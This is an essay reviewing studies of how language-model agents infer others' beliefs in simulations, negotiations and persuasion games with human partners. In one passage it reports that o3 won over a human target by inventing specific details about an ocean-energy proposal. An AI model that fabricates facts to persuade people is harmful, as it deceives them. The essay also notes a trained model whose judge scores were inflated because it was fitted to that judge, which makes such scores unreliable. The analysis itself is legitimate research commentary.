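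These examples are the most useful part of the study because they show what went wrong, which a pass rate cannot. Some of the classifications are debatable. In the main example of an agent not telling its teammates something, Agent 1 opens a fridge and never mentions it. But opening the fridge met that physical goal, so the silence alone cannot have caused the failure. The agents were also still missing a bottle.

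Some of the reported failures over private goals are also open to other interpretations. The tasks' private goals are not supposed to conflict directly with the shared one, but in one example the team has to leave a fridge open while Agent 1 has a private instruction to leave it closed. Agent 1 announces that it will close the fridge, and does. Juneja and colleagues treat this as a failure to foresee how teammates would react, but the agent could equally be following one of two contradictory instructions. They also count it as a failure when agents reveal conflicting goals in their first messages, which many people would consider a sensible way to begin.

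Juneja and colleagues stopped at depth 3 because deeper nesting is hard "even for humans", but they did not test any people, so nobody knows how often three strangers with a message or two each would get the frame onto the right cabinet. A human score near 90 percent would make the models' results look poor, while one near 20 percent would suggest that the tasks are very hard. People would not necessarily do better than the models. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, reports that GPT-5 outperformed the human participants in another 2026 test that requires the model to act.

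### Supplying the beliefs

A full-information baseline removes the asymmetry. Another control keeps the asymmetry but tells the model what each agent believes, so the model only has to use that information. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this control to an existing household simulation. One model acts as coordinator, reading the whole history, including who saw and heard what, and then assigning work, sending messages or ordering a search.

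| | Beliefs identified (%) | Tasks solved (%) | Tasks solved when given the correct beliefs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.2 | 95.0 | 92.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.7 | 95.0 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 62.8 | 55.0 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.3 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3 | 12.5 | 20.0 |

The largest Qwen model gained eight more successes in 40 tasks, so part of its difficulty was working out who believed what. The 9-billion-parameter model had a different problem, which was that in 35 of its 40 episodes it spent its turns exploring and never assigned any work. When given the correct beliefs and asked where a particular agent would fetch an object, it was right 216 times out of 218. We can therefore infer almost nothing from its low score about how well it understands other agents' beliefs.

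Claude's results show the opposite pattern. It solved nearly every task although it got more than a quarter of the beliefs wrong, mostly by failing to recognize that an agent didn't know where something was. A coordinator needs only the beliefs that affect the next assignment, and it can sometimes make up for the rest by ordering a search.

Yin and colleagues also ran three fixed scripts without a language model. The script that started from what each agent believed finished 42 of 43 tasks, while the one that started from the objects' true locations finished 13, which confirms that success depends on who knows what. But the third script, which explored first, finished 39, close to the best models. Agents can evidently do well in this house by searching, without tracking anyone's beliefs. EnactToM prevents much of this searching by restricting access to rooms.

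The high scores are compatible with EnactToM's low ones because the coordinator sees everything, while each agent in EnactToM sees only its own part of the house. Yin and colleagues also used newer models and did not select the tasks for difficulty. Together, the studies suggest that strong models struggle mainly with coordinating from several partial views, but no experiment has yet changed only that factor.

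A second part of the study uses calendars instead of a house. Five agents know different things about one another's commitments, and the model has to write the best schedule that each agent could propose from its own information. On one matched set of stories, Claude identified every agent's beliefs correctly but wrote the best schedule only 67.9 percent of the time, so here it was better at answering questions about beliefs than at acting on them. However, most of these cases were a poor test of perspective-taking, because in 96.1 percent of them the best schedule given the true calendars was also a correct answer for the less informed agent. Only 19 cases required a different schedule. Gemini solved all 19, while Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol solved ten each.

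### What related tests add

SymmToM, the grid world in which agents exchange information, is similar to these simulations but older and simpler. Its agents learn by reinforcement, and all of them can move, speak and listen, so none has the fixed role of teacher or learner. They did worse than agents that had direct access to what everyone knew. This comparison is much the same control as supplying the beliefs, but it uses trained agents instead of language models.

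*PARTNR* (2024) contains 100,000 everyday household tasks written in ordinary language, and the survey *Multi-agent Embodied AI* (2025) reports that it includes 60 houses and 5,819 different objects. Its tasks may involve places, an order of events, or agents with different abilities. People can take part through a human-in-the-loop system, and the survey reports that language-model planners still lag behind human collaborators. But Juneja and colleagues point out that *PARTNR* does not give its agents different information. A team can fail a task because of bad planning, and the design does not require anyone to consider what a partner knows.

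*MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) includes a person who is visibly mistaken, which the other household tests lack. In one of its 590 simulated scenes, Alice leaves an apple on the table and goes out, and David puts it in the fridge. Alice then comes back and walks around. The model is given a video of the scene and must describe what is happening, what Alice believes and what a helpful robot should do. The reference answer is to open the fridge, pick up the apple and take it to Alice. In some scenes the camera does not show where the object went, and the robot should just tell the person that the object has moved.

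Zhang and colleagues score these plans by how many steps match the reference answer, without carrying them out. Nine trained people matched 26.3 percent of the steps, compared with 2.9 percent for GPT-4o and 2.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The measure is probably rejecting good plans, since even trained people scored so low. For example, telling Alice to look in the fridge would correct her belief just as well, but would match no step of the reference. On the study's other measure, GPT-4o rates the consistency of the whole answer, and both Gemini models scored higher than the people. *MindPower* has the right kind of situation for a test of helpfulness, but it needs a simulator that runs the plan and checks whether Alice gets her apple.

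*LLM-Hanabi* (2025) uses a card game instead of a household simulation. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own, and a team does well only if its members give hints that the others can interpret. The agents write down their reasoning whenever they give a hint, and a language model scores these statements afterwards. The benchmark therefore produces a game score and a theory-of-mind score from the same episodes. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini received almost identical theory-of-mind scores, 75.8 and 76.0, but averaged 7.2 and 25.6 points in the game. This difference may come from the memory and planning that Hanabi also requires. Every model in the published comparison scored lower on second-order statements than on first-order ones.

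*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) places two agents in a 3D scene with two boxes, one of which holds a reward. Only one agent knows which box it is, and it has to help or mislead the other through its movements, gaze, facial expression and occasional speech. The study tested 11 vision-language models with and without an instruction for the informed agent to take its partner's beliefs into account. The instruction made no reliable difference to behavior. Most models did not produce movements or glances that pointed consistently at either box, and several chose a box mainly by its position. All the models were open and had fewer than 15 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger models.

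### Physical robots

Tests on physical robots are scarce, although *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) traces the idea to a 2002 paper by Brian Scassellati on a humanoid robot. *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior* (2026) describes a system Sandra Devin and Rachid Alami built in 2016 that estimates what a human partner knows during a shared plan and supplies missing information when needed. Zhang and colleagues leave real robots to future work.

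In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), a person and a robot arm sit on opposite sides of a small building area and take turns placing colored pieces. Each has a private picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, and the structure has to match both. The robot's language model, GPT-5.4 nano, considers four pictures the person might have. For each, it predicts what the person would do, compares the prediction with what the person did, and raises or lowers the probability of that picture.

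Five graduate students worked with three versions of the robot. They needed an average of 5.2 steps when the robot estimated their goal and 6.4 when it used the same planner without the estimate. Everyone finished the structure in both conditions. The probability that the robot gave to the correct picture also rose after each update. However, a difference of 1.2 steps among five people is only weak evidence that the estimate helped. The robot had to choose among four listed goals, which is far easier than working out an unknown one, and the students could tell it where to put a piece. The study also concerns what a partner wants and does not test whether a robot notices that its partner is mistaken.

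The third version learned the game through reinforcement learning, playing with another trained program. In simulation, such pairs finished all ten of their games, taking an average of five steps. When the same method was tested with five people, one finished the structure and the other four gave up in frustration.

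## Conversations between AI agents with hidden goals

Most conversations don't produce a result that a program can check, so researchers have usually had raters score them. Much of this work follows *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), in which two agents play characters with private goals. A person or another language model then reads the conversation and scores both agents.

### Role-play with seven scores

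In one scenario, a man is selling an antique chair on his patio for $100. The buyer's private goal is to get it for $80, and the seller's is to get $90. Each agent also plays a character with an occupation, a personality, values and a secret. Agents playing friends, relatives or romantic partners can see everything about each other's characters except the secrets, acquaintances see a few basics such as name and occupation, and strangers see nothing.

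The agents interact in text, taking turns to speak, gesture, take a physical action, do nothing or leave. The conversation ends when an agent leaves or after 20 turns. GPT-4 generated the 90 scenarios and 40 characters, and the researchers checked them by hand.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 and human raters score the same 200 conversations to find out whether GPT-4 could replace the humans. The last two columns give the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the average human scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no linear relationship.

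| Score | Range | What it covers | Match when models play | Match when people play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved its private goal | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Finances | −5 to 5 | Money and other material gains or losses | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship got better or worse | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the behavior was natural and in character | 0.45 | 0.27 |
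| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Breaches of norms or laws | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether the character learned something new and important | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Whether the character gave away what it wanted to hide | 0.22 | none given |

GPT-4 was a fair substitute for human raters on goals, although its scores correlated with theirs at 0.71 and so account for only about half of the variation in the human scores (0.71² ≈ 0.5). When models played, GPT-4's scores matched the human ones weakly on knowledge and most weakly on secrets, the two scores that depend most on who knows what. The weak match on secrets may partly be because agents seldom revealed them, so those scores varied little. The human raters also agreed only moderately with one another. Where GPT-4 differed from them, it tended to give higher scores.

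GPT-4 was also the best player among the four models tested, with an average goal score of 7.62. But on 20 hard tasks with human partners, it scored 4.85 and the humans scored 5.95. In one bargaining task, GPT-4 opened with its target price of $454, so the seller could only push it higher, while people opened at $400. The researchers chose the 20 hard tasks because GPT-4 did badly on them, so the gap would probably be smaller on an ordinary sample.

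Later studies differ on how far such judges can be trusted. *Sentipolis* (2026) reports an agreement of 0.83 between model judges and trained linguists, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But this figure pools all the scores, and the highest agreement on any single score was only 0.73, for believability. Pooling inflates agreement when some scores are usually high and others usually near zero, because raters can agree on that pattern without agreeing about any particular conversation. In *SocialArena* (2026), individual annotators matched the experts' verdict 84 percent of the time, and every model judge did substantially worse.

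In *SocialGym*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) avoided the need for a judge by using 22 games whose rules decide who wins. For example, a program can check whether a player said the secret word. They also had a Qwen model apply SOTOPIA's seven scores to the same games. The player with the better result got the better average score in 92.5 percent of 15,501 pairs, counting ties as half. However, the model could read the result in the transcript, so the agreement partly reflects whether it noticed who had won. Without the goal score, agreement fell to 81 percent.

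A judge becomes less reliable when developers train on its scores. *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained a small Mistral model on conversations that GPT-4 had given high goal scores. On hard tasks, GPT-4 then gave the trained model 5.71, close to its 5.89 for itself. Human raters gave the two models 4.29 and 5.25. GPT-4 therefore overrated the trained model by 1.42 points and itself by only 0.64, so some of the trained model's apparent progress came from fitting GPT-4's scoring. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) also uses goal scores from a model judge as its main training signal.

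### Forty conversations in a row

SOTOPIA's conversations are independent, so an agent never needs to remember its partner. *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) runs pairs of characters through 40 consecutive conversations and gives the agents a memory of the earlier ones.

People used this history well. In the second episode, one participant's partner offered pizza and the choice of the next night's film in return for choosing that night's film. When the two had to agree on a film again in episode 32, the participant made the same offer and got to choose the film.

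When the prompt contained every past conversation in full, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 did worse as the history grew. They confused old goals with current ones, and sometimes their own character with the partner's. When Goel and Zhu replaced each conversation with a summary of 200 to 300 words, GPT-4o and Gemini kept near-perfect scores. But most of the scenarios required no information from earlier episodes, so these scores show only that the summarized history didn't hurt performance.

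The researchers then wrote five scenarios that did draw on earlier ones. The models' goal scores dropped to between 6.6 and 6.9, while people's scores held steady. GPT-4o scored 5.9 on the same scenarios without memory, so remembering its past interactions with the partner raised its score by about one point out of ten.

GPT-4 was also the judge here, and in late episodes it gave high believability scores to agents that repeated themselves or ignored direct questions. Goel and Zhu therefore added a checklist of eight faults and subtracted five of the ten points for each fault found. A human annotator agreed with 84 percent of 800 checklist ratings. However, the annotator found no fault in 72 of the 400 cases where GPT-4 recorded one, and two such errors would reduce a perfect score to zero. People's scores stayed high under the same checklist, so the checklist can't explain the whole decline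 in the models' believability, but the size of that decline depends heavily on the penalty.

### What a good transcript can hide

A more basic limitation is that even a judge that always agreed with people would have access only to what the agents said and did. Suppose the buyer and seller settle on $85 for the chair. They may have worked out each other's limits, or they may both have a habit of splitting the difference. The conversation could be the same either way, and it would then deserve the same score.

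*Is this the real life?* (2024) shows that natural dialogue is weak evidence of understanding. It compared a single model that wrote both sides of a conversation, knowing everything about both characters, with two agents that each had only their own private information. The single model achieved the characters' goals more often and produced more natural dialogue, without having to infer what either character wanted.

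Goal scores provide some evidence of whether an agent understands its partner, since an agent that badly misreads its partner will often fail. But to distinguish understanding from luck or habit, researchers need a record of the partner's private instructions and a way to ask the agent what it inferred about them.

### Negotiations with a known best deal

*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test out of negotiations over a job offer or a supply contract. Each of the 40 scenarios has five issues, each with five possible settings, which makes 5⁵ = 3,125 possible deals. Each side has a private table that divides 100 points among the issues, so a computer can calculate what every deal is worth to both sides.

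A made-up job offer shows how this works. Assume that points rise evenly from one setting to the next.

| Issue | Candidate's points | Employer's points | Relation between the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacation | 35 | 12 | Opposed, but matters more to the candidate |
| Start date | 13 | 36 | Opposed, but matters more to the employer |
| Salary | 25 | 25 | Opposed and equally important |
| Office location | 20 | 22 | Both want the same office |
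| Parking | 7 | 5 | Opposed, but minor |

If they split the difference on everything, each side gets 50 points. Suppose instead that the candidate gets the vacation, the employer gets the start date, and both get the office they want, while they still split salary and parking. The candidate then gets 71 points and the employer 73.

A deal is Pareto optimal if no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off. The second deal meets this condition, but splitting everything does not. The office is the easiest gain because the two sides already agree on it and only have to notice that they do.

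Two model families negotiated each scenario four times, for a total of 160 negotiations. In each scenario, each family played each side twice, once when the agents had to be honest about their priorities and once when they could mislead. Each agent saw the list of issues, its own table, the conversation so far and the score below which it should walk away. On every turn, it sent a message and a complete proposal, and said whether it accepted the other side's last proposal.

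| | Agents' deals | Average acceptable deal |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimal | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Best setting on the issue where both sides agree | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |

The agents reached agreement in 96.2 percent of negotiations, after about six turns on average. But only one of the 154 deals was Pareto optimal, and 76.6 percent missed the best setting on the issue where both sides wanted the same thing. The right-hand column gives the average over all deals that both sides would have accepted, which is the expected result of picking one at random. The agents achieved slightly more joint value than random choice would, but were no better at finding Pareto optimal deals or the best setting on the shared issue.

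A deal can miss Pareto optimality by a single point, but these agents fell well short, losing about a fifth of the available value. Permission to mislead made little difference. The agents lost 19.5 percent when they had to be honest and 21.6 percent when they didn't, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

### The same transcript with a different reader

Li and colleagues then kept the transcripts fixed and asked a model what each negotiator's partner wanted. They asked nine versions of the question for each side of all 160 negotiations, or 2,880 probes. The model had to name the partner's top priority, rank and weight the issues, identify which were shared, and estimate the partner's walk-away score. The offers in each transcript stayed the same, so the researchers could vary one other factor at a time.

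In the basic version, the reader found the partner's top priority 51.2 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. It recognized the shared issue in 36.9 percent of cases. Its estimate of the walk-away score was off by 22.9 points on average. When the prompt described the partner as senior, the estimate rose by 1.10 points and the error by 1.09, so the estimates must nearly always have been too high, meaning the reader took partners to be harder to satisfy than they were.

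The projection test gives an outside reader of the negotiation transcript a private payoff table that either matches the partner's or is opposed to it. This table gives no information about what the partner wants, so a reader who relied only on the transcript would give the same answers with either table. The model named the correct top priority 66.6 percent of the time with the matching table and 51.6 percent with the opposed one.

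Li and colleagues call this egocentric projection: an agent fills gaps in the evidence about its partner with its own preferences. When the two agents' preferences match, projection gives the right answer without any inference. A test whose characters want similar things will therefore overstate how well models infer others' mental states.

Other cues had less effect. Accuracy was 52.5 percent when the researchers reworded the partner's messages in an assertive tone and 47.2 percent when they used an accommodating tone. Calling the partner senior or junior did not change accuracy.

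Two things complicate the interpretation. When people tend to want similar things, one's own preferences are some evidence of what a stranger wants, so relying on them is not always a mistake. The model may also have copied from the reader's table, which was the only complete set of weights in the prompt, when asked to fill in a similar one. Presenting the same numbers as an unrelated third party's preferences would help separate copying from projection.

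Another probe asked the negotiator what its partner believed the negotiator's top priority was. The answers matched the partner's reported belief 72.5 percent of the time, although such beliefs were correct only 51.2 percent of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that agents track the conversation better than they infer the mental states behind it. But the same model supplied both the belief and the prediction, so some of the agreement may only reflect one model interpreting a transcript the same way twice.

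### Taking part or reading along

Li and colleagues infer that having negotiated a deal gives no advantage over reading someone else's transcript. The reader identified the partner's top priority 51.2 percent of the time when the prompt addressed it as the negotiator and 53.8 percent of the time when the prompt addressed it as an outsider, a difference that could be due to chance.

The experiment cannot support a claim that strong. A single model answered all the probes, but models from two families had done the negotiating, so in at least half the cases the model answering as the "negotiator" had not negotiated. Both versions of the prompt also contained the same transcript. They differed mainly in whether the model was told it had taken part in the negotiation, and this evidently made little difference.

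People who take part in a conversation can learn more because they can steer it, for example by asking which office the other side prefers or making an offer to see how the other side reacts. An outside reader also benefits from those choices, so to measure the value of steering, researchers would have to compare agents that steer their own negotiations with agents that receive transcripts of conversations they had no say in. The audit does provide evidence against the weaker claim that putting a model into an interaction will by itself make it better at reading its partner.

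### How far the audit's results reach

Li and colleagues do not name the two model families, so readers cannot tell how close those models were to the leading models of 2026. They also did not test people. Psychologists have long known that human negotiators tend to assume conflict where interests coincide, so people might also often miss the shared issue. The scenarios are artificial, and every result about mental states depends on one reader model.

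Some agents do reach good deals. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents bargaining in a simulated supply chain agreed 98.9 percent of the time and realized 95.4 percent of the available value. But they were slow, taking about three rounds where ideal bargainers would need little more than one, and accounting for this delay reduced the realized value to 66.2 percent.

The audit also doesn't establish whether poor understanding caused the poor deals. Negotiations captured the shared issue more often when the reader later understood the partner better, at 26.7 percent compared with 18.8 percent. But only 36 deals captured it at all, and joint losses hardly differed between the two groups.

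Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested the causal question more directly by giving some agents a ranked list of their partner's priorities. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, and the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. The informed agents' written reasoning soon reflected their partner's priorities accurately.

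This knowledge did not reliably help the agent that had it. Results were scored from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (an ideal deal). When only the seller was informed, the buyer's average score rose from 0.650 to 0.719, while the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402, a drop that could be due to chance. Sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for anything in return, and the final price depended more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

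Informing both sides brought deals closer to Pareto optimal, cutting the average distance from 0.084 to 0.053, so missing knowledge seems to explain some of the waste in such negotiations. Cosentino and colleagues also had the agents write down, before each offer, what they would give and ask for. This brought informed agents' deals no closer to Pareto optimal, and the share of their negotiations that ended without agreement rose from 13 to 20 percent.

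## Live tests with human partners

When two AI agents negotiate, researchers list each agent's preferences in a table in its prompt. A human partner has their own beliefs and preferences, which may be vague or change partway through, and researchers can usually learn them only by asking. People also repair misunderstandings by questioning puzzling messages, correcting a partner's mistaken beliefs, and volunteering information. They also have beliefs about the AI's mind. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which most of a representative US sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT. What people think an AI knows will presumably affect what they tell it.

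Testing an agent with a human partner is more realistic than testing it with a program, but it makes the agent's mental-state reasoning harder to measure, because the person may account for much of the pair's performance.

### Builders with half a recipe each

Early work of this kind recorded people playing with each other. *MindCraft* (Bara, CH-Wang and Chai, 2021) had pairs of people build in a modified version of the video game Minecraft. Each pair had to produce a certain block by mining materials and stacking them in the right combinations. Each player had only part of the recipe and tools that worked on only some of the blocks, and the two could talk only through the in-game chat. In one game, a player asked how to make soul sand. The partner replied that they didn't know how to make black wool, which soul sand requires. The two exchanged what they knew and soon finished.

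Every 75 seconds the game paused and both players answered three questions, about which materials they had made, who knew how to make what, and what each was making then. The questions were paired, so while one player answered "Do you know how to make yellow wool?", the other said whether their partner knew. The partner's own report therefore determined the correct answer, whereas in most grid worlds a rule determines it.

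The dataset contains 100 games by 29 people, averaging about seven minutes each. Players agreed about finished steps roughly 80 percent of the time throughout, since both could see the results. Agreement about what the partner was currently making began at around 12 percent and passed 60 percent by the end. In a pilot with eight games per condition, pairs exchanged an average of 10 messages when they shared the whole recipe and all the tools, and 28 when both differed. The shared condition serves as a full-information baseline, and the comparison suggests that differences in knowledge and tools led people to talk more.

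In MindCraft, the model received one player's video, chat and partial recipe from a recorded game and answered the pop-up questions in that player's place. It never played the game itself, although Ma and colleagues counted MindCraft among the few benchmarks that make the model a participant. *Towards Collaborative Plan Acquisition through Theory of Mind Modeling in Situated Dialogue* (Bara, Ma and colleagues, 2023) added 60 games and trained models to recognize the purpose of each chat message, such as asking or instructing. The F1 scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100 and penalize both false alarms and misses.

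| Question about the partner | Answer options | Best model, 2021 | Best model, 2023 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the partner finished this step? | 3 | 53.6 | 59.3 | 67 |
| Does the partner know how to make this? | 3 | 49.1 | 57.6 | 58 |
| What is the partner making now? | 21 | 8.5 | 14.9 | 46 |

The models were almost as good as people at judging what their partner knew, but mainly because people weren't very good at it either. Low scores are a drawback of using partners' real beliefs as the right answers. A partner may answer a pop-up carelessly, or may have just learned something that nobody else could have noticed, so a perfect score is probably impossible. The pop-ups may also change how people play, because being asked what their partner knows gives players a reason to ask their partner.

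The 2023 study also introduced a problem called collaborative plan acquisition. Each player starts with some of the links in the recipe, and a model has to work out which links each player lacks. Models given one player's side of the game scored about 20 on what that player lacked and over 70 on what the partner lacked. Bara and colleagues conclude that an agent does better to tell its partner what the partner is missing than to guess at the gaps in its own plan.

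The advice is sensible, but the gap comes mostly from the number of possible answers rather than from reasoning about minds. Together, the players always hold the whole recipe, so any link B lacks must be one of the few that A already has. A link that A lacks could be almost any of the 90 possible among ten materials. A score of 70 is also less impressive than it looks, because a model that answered "missing" every time would score 67 if B lacked half of A's links.

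All of these recordings are of people talking to each other. Bara and colleagues expect conversations with an AI partner to contain more confirmations, repetitions and corrections, so a model trained on the recordings might perform poorly in a live game.

### A target that answers only when asked

In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), the model takes part in the conversation. In the task, MindGames (unrelated to a 2023 logic benchmark of the same name), a persuader tries to talk a target into choosing one of three proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, including four that the target doesn't know.

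Suppose the target values safety, speed and trust equally, counting 1 point for each rise and −1 for each fall. It knows that Proposal C raises trust. It doesn't know that A raises speed, that C lowers safety, or that B raises both speed and trust. The persuader wants A.

| Proposal | Target's score at the start | After hearing that A raises speed and C lowers safety | After hearing all four facts |
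|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The persuader wins by disclosing two facts and withholding the other two. If the persuader discloses everything, the target chooses B. If the persuader praises only A, A and C tie and the target stays with C.

The best facts to disclose depend on what the target knows and wants. In the "revealed" condition, the persuader can read this information on the screen and could win with a single message. In the "hidden" condition, the persuader has to ask for it. The target in this version is a program that answers truthfully when asked and never volunteers information. It always picks the proposal with the highest score, so flattery and rhetoric have no effect on it.

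A persuader who disclosed *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, would win with probability

*P*(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding the two harmful facts, and the bracketed term is the chance that both helpful facts come up among the remaining seven. The product peaks at 7.5 percent when *n* is 6, and the researchers rounded this up to 10 percent as their benchmark for chance.

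Moore and colleagues recruited 124 people online, who played 202 hidden and 199 revealed games of up to eight messages each and earned a $1 bonus for every win. People won 29 percent of the hidden games and 22 percent of the revealed ones, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78 percent of the revealed games but did no better than the chance benchmark in the hidden ones. Its exact hidden score is unclear because they report it as 11 points below people's, which would be 18 percent, but also report a gain of 68 points from hidden to revealed, which would make it 10 percent.

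The transcripts show where the models went wrong. People asked about everything the target knew and wanted in around 40 percent of games, while no model did so in more than 23 percent. In its first message, o1-preview disclosed an average of 2.3 facts, compared with 0.5 for people. People's success rate in hidden games rose from zero after one message to 29 percent after eight. The models did about as well with one message as with eight.

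Moore and colleagues infer that people have a causal model of other minds, in which beliefs and desires produce choices, and that language models lack one. Their follow-up tests point to a narrower problem. When o1-preview had to choose explicitly on each turn between disclosing a fact and asking a question, it won 80 percent of hidden games, about as many as when it could see the answers. With an example of a well-played game in its prompt, it won 60 percent. Each figure rests on only 20 games, but they suggest that the model could use information about the target and mostly did not ask for it unprompted. GPT-4 had a similar difficulty in Thinking for Doing, where it did much better when given a hint identifying the kind of information that mattered.

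The human scores are also hard to interpret. People who could see the target's preferences did no better than people who couldn't, which is odd if the game measures how well players discover those preferences. Players must track up to 17 pieces of information, and Moore and colleagues suspect that many participants never fully understood the instructions. Individual results ranged from winning every game to winning none.

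### The same game with human targets

The follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), tested a later OpenAI reasoning model, o3, in three experiments. The first kept the program as the target and reused the human results from 2025.

In the second experiment, people played the target. Each target was assigned values, such as liking safety and disliking speed, and could earn a bonus for choosing well by those values. The researchers recruited 152 people as persuaders and targets. The third experiment had 79 participants. Its targets used their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or to o3.

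| Persuaded the target, % (games) | People, hidden | People, revealed | o3, hidden | o3, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program as target | 29 (202) | 22 (199) | 6 (about 200) | 65 (about 200) |
| Person with assigned values | 34 (44) | 35 (62) | 51 (43) | 66 (35) |
| Person with own values | 37 (57) | 54 (48) | 43 (23) | 94 (18) |

Against the program, o3 repeated o1-preview's pattern, but its success in the hidden condition rose from 6 to 51 percent when it faced people. In both later experiments, it beat human persuaders in the revealed condition. It also led in the hidden condition, but those leads could be due to chance.

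The figure of 94 percent comes from 17 wins in 18 games. The researchers planned 200 games per condition but cut this to 100 when too many participants dropped out. They then excluded every game in which the target's choice before the conversation was not the best one by that target's values. This removed 182 of the 366 finished games in the second experiment and 224 of 370 in the third. When they put these games back, o3's lead over people in the revealed condition held up, but the difference between o3's hidden and revealed results in the third experiment did not.

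The exclusions also indicate that people's real preferences are hard to capture in three ratings. In the third experiment, the survey predicted the target's first choice in only 39 percent of finished games, while picking one of the three proposals at random would have been right 33 percent of the time. A test that relies on such ratings therefore can't show with much confidence whether a persuader read the person correctly.

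### Persuasion without inquiry

To find out how o3 had persuaded people, Moore and colleagues calculated what the program would have chosen given the facts disclosed in each conversation. In the hidden games with assigned values, o3 persuaded 51 percent of people, but the same disclosures would have persuaded the program only 2 percent of the time. Human persuaders succeeded with 34 percent of people, and their disclosures would also have persuaded the program only 2 percent of the time. With human targets, o3 asked about the target's knowledge or wishes only 0.4 times per game, compared with 4.7 times when the target was the program.

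The program is a strict test, so these 2 percent figures probably understate how well the persuaders chose their facts. It does not change its choice when two proposals tie, whereas a person may be happy to help the other player at no loss to themselves. It also relies on GPT-4o to detect when a message discloses a fact, and in a check of 74 messages GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 that did. Even so, missed messages alone are unlikely to explain a gap of 49 points.

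People gave the persuaders several other ways to win. Some targets stated their priorities without being asked, which removed the step o3 was worst at. Some games contained a proposal that was better for both sides than the target's first choice, so agreeing was reasonable. Human targets did better by their assigned values than the program would have in 19 percent of games and almost never did worse, so most of this persuasion did not work by talking people into bad choices.

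Some of o3's successful persuasion relied on invented details. When a human target with real preferences asked how a proposal for ocean energy would strengthen marine ecosystems, o3 described shielded turbines, light moorings and a 2 percent levy for restoring kelp beds. o3 knew from the game only whether each proposal would raise or lower energy production, marine health and coastal income, so it must have made these details up. The target chose o3's proposal. o3 could do this without knowing what the target believed, by giving a plausible answer to whatever the target asked.

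Moore and colleagues also suggest that o3 succeeded by flooding people with information, but their own statistical controls give this little support. Although o3 disclosed far more facts than human persuaders and wrote messages more than twice as long, the number of facts disclosed did not predict success in either experiment with human targets. With assigned values, longer messages were associated with less success after controlling for persuader type and condition.

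If success with people were the measure of theory of mind, o3 would have passed. Before the first experiment, Moore and colleagues predicted that a persuader that reasons about the target's mind would do well in the hidden condition and gain little from having the answers revealed. With human targets playing a role, o3 fit both predictions. It scored far above chance in hidden games, and its gain from 51 to 66 percent when the answers were revealed could be due to chance. Only the contrast with the program and the count of questions asked showed that o3 had succeeded by some means other than reasoning about the target's mind.

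The opposite error is also possible. Human persuaders won 29 percent of hidden games against the program, in which they had to find out what it knew and wanted. With people, they asked fewer questions, and the information they disclosed would hardly ever have persuaded the program. They were still able to find out what a partner knew and wanted, but could manage without doing so because their human partners were cooperative.

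Functional theory of mind doesn't require an agent to work out its partner's beliefs, but it does require behavior that suits that particular partner. o3 used much the same approach, with many facts and few questions, on nearly everyone, so its success may not show functional theory of mind. A better test would be to show the messages o3 wrote for one target to another target with different values. If they worked equally well, o3 would have been persuasive without adapting to anyone. Riemer and colleagues apply the same idea when they check how much an agent loses by playing the best response to the wrong partner.

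### Whether newer models ask

The o3 result does not show how current models would perform, because o3 dates from April 2025. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that o3 may have failed against the program because it plans poorly over several steps, or because it is poorly suited to a partner that never helps.

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, found that GPT-5 could plan changes to people's beliefs, at least when the people were simulated. In their task, which reverses the Sally–Anne story, the model moves objects and sends characters in and out of rooms until a character holds a specified belief. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 percent of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the 40 human participants, although its results varied more than theirs between settings, such as a hospital or a hotel. Creating false beliefs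 was harder than creating true ones for both models and people, because it requires keeping something out of a character's sight.

This is consistent with the MindGames results. The characters in Slater and colleagues' task believe whatever follows from what they have seen, so the model can work out their beliefs without asking anyone. The task resembles the revealed condition in MindGames, where o3 also beat people.

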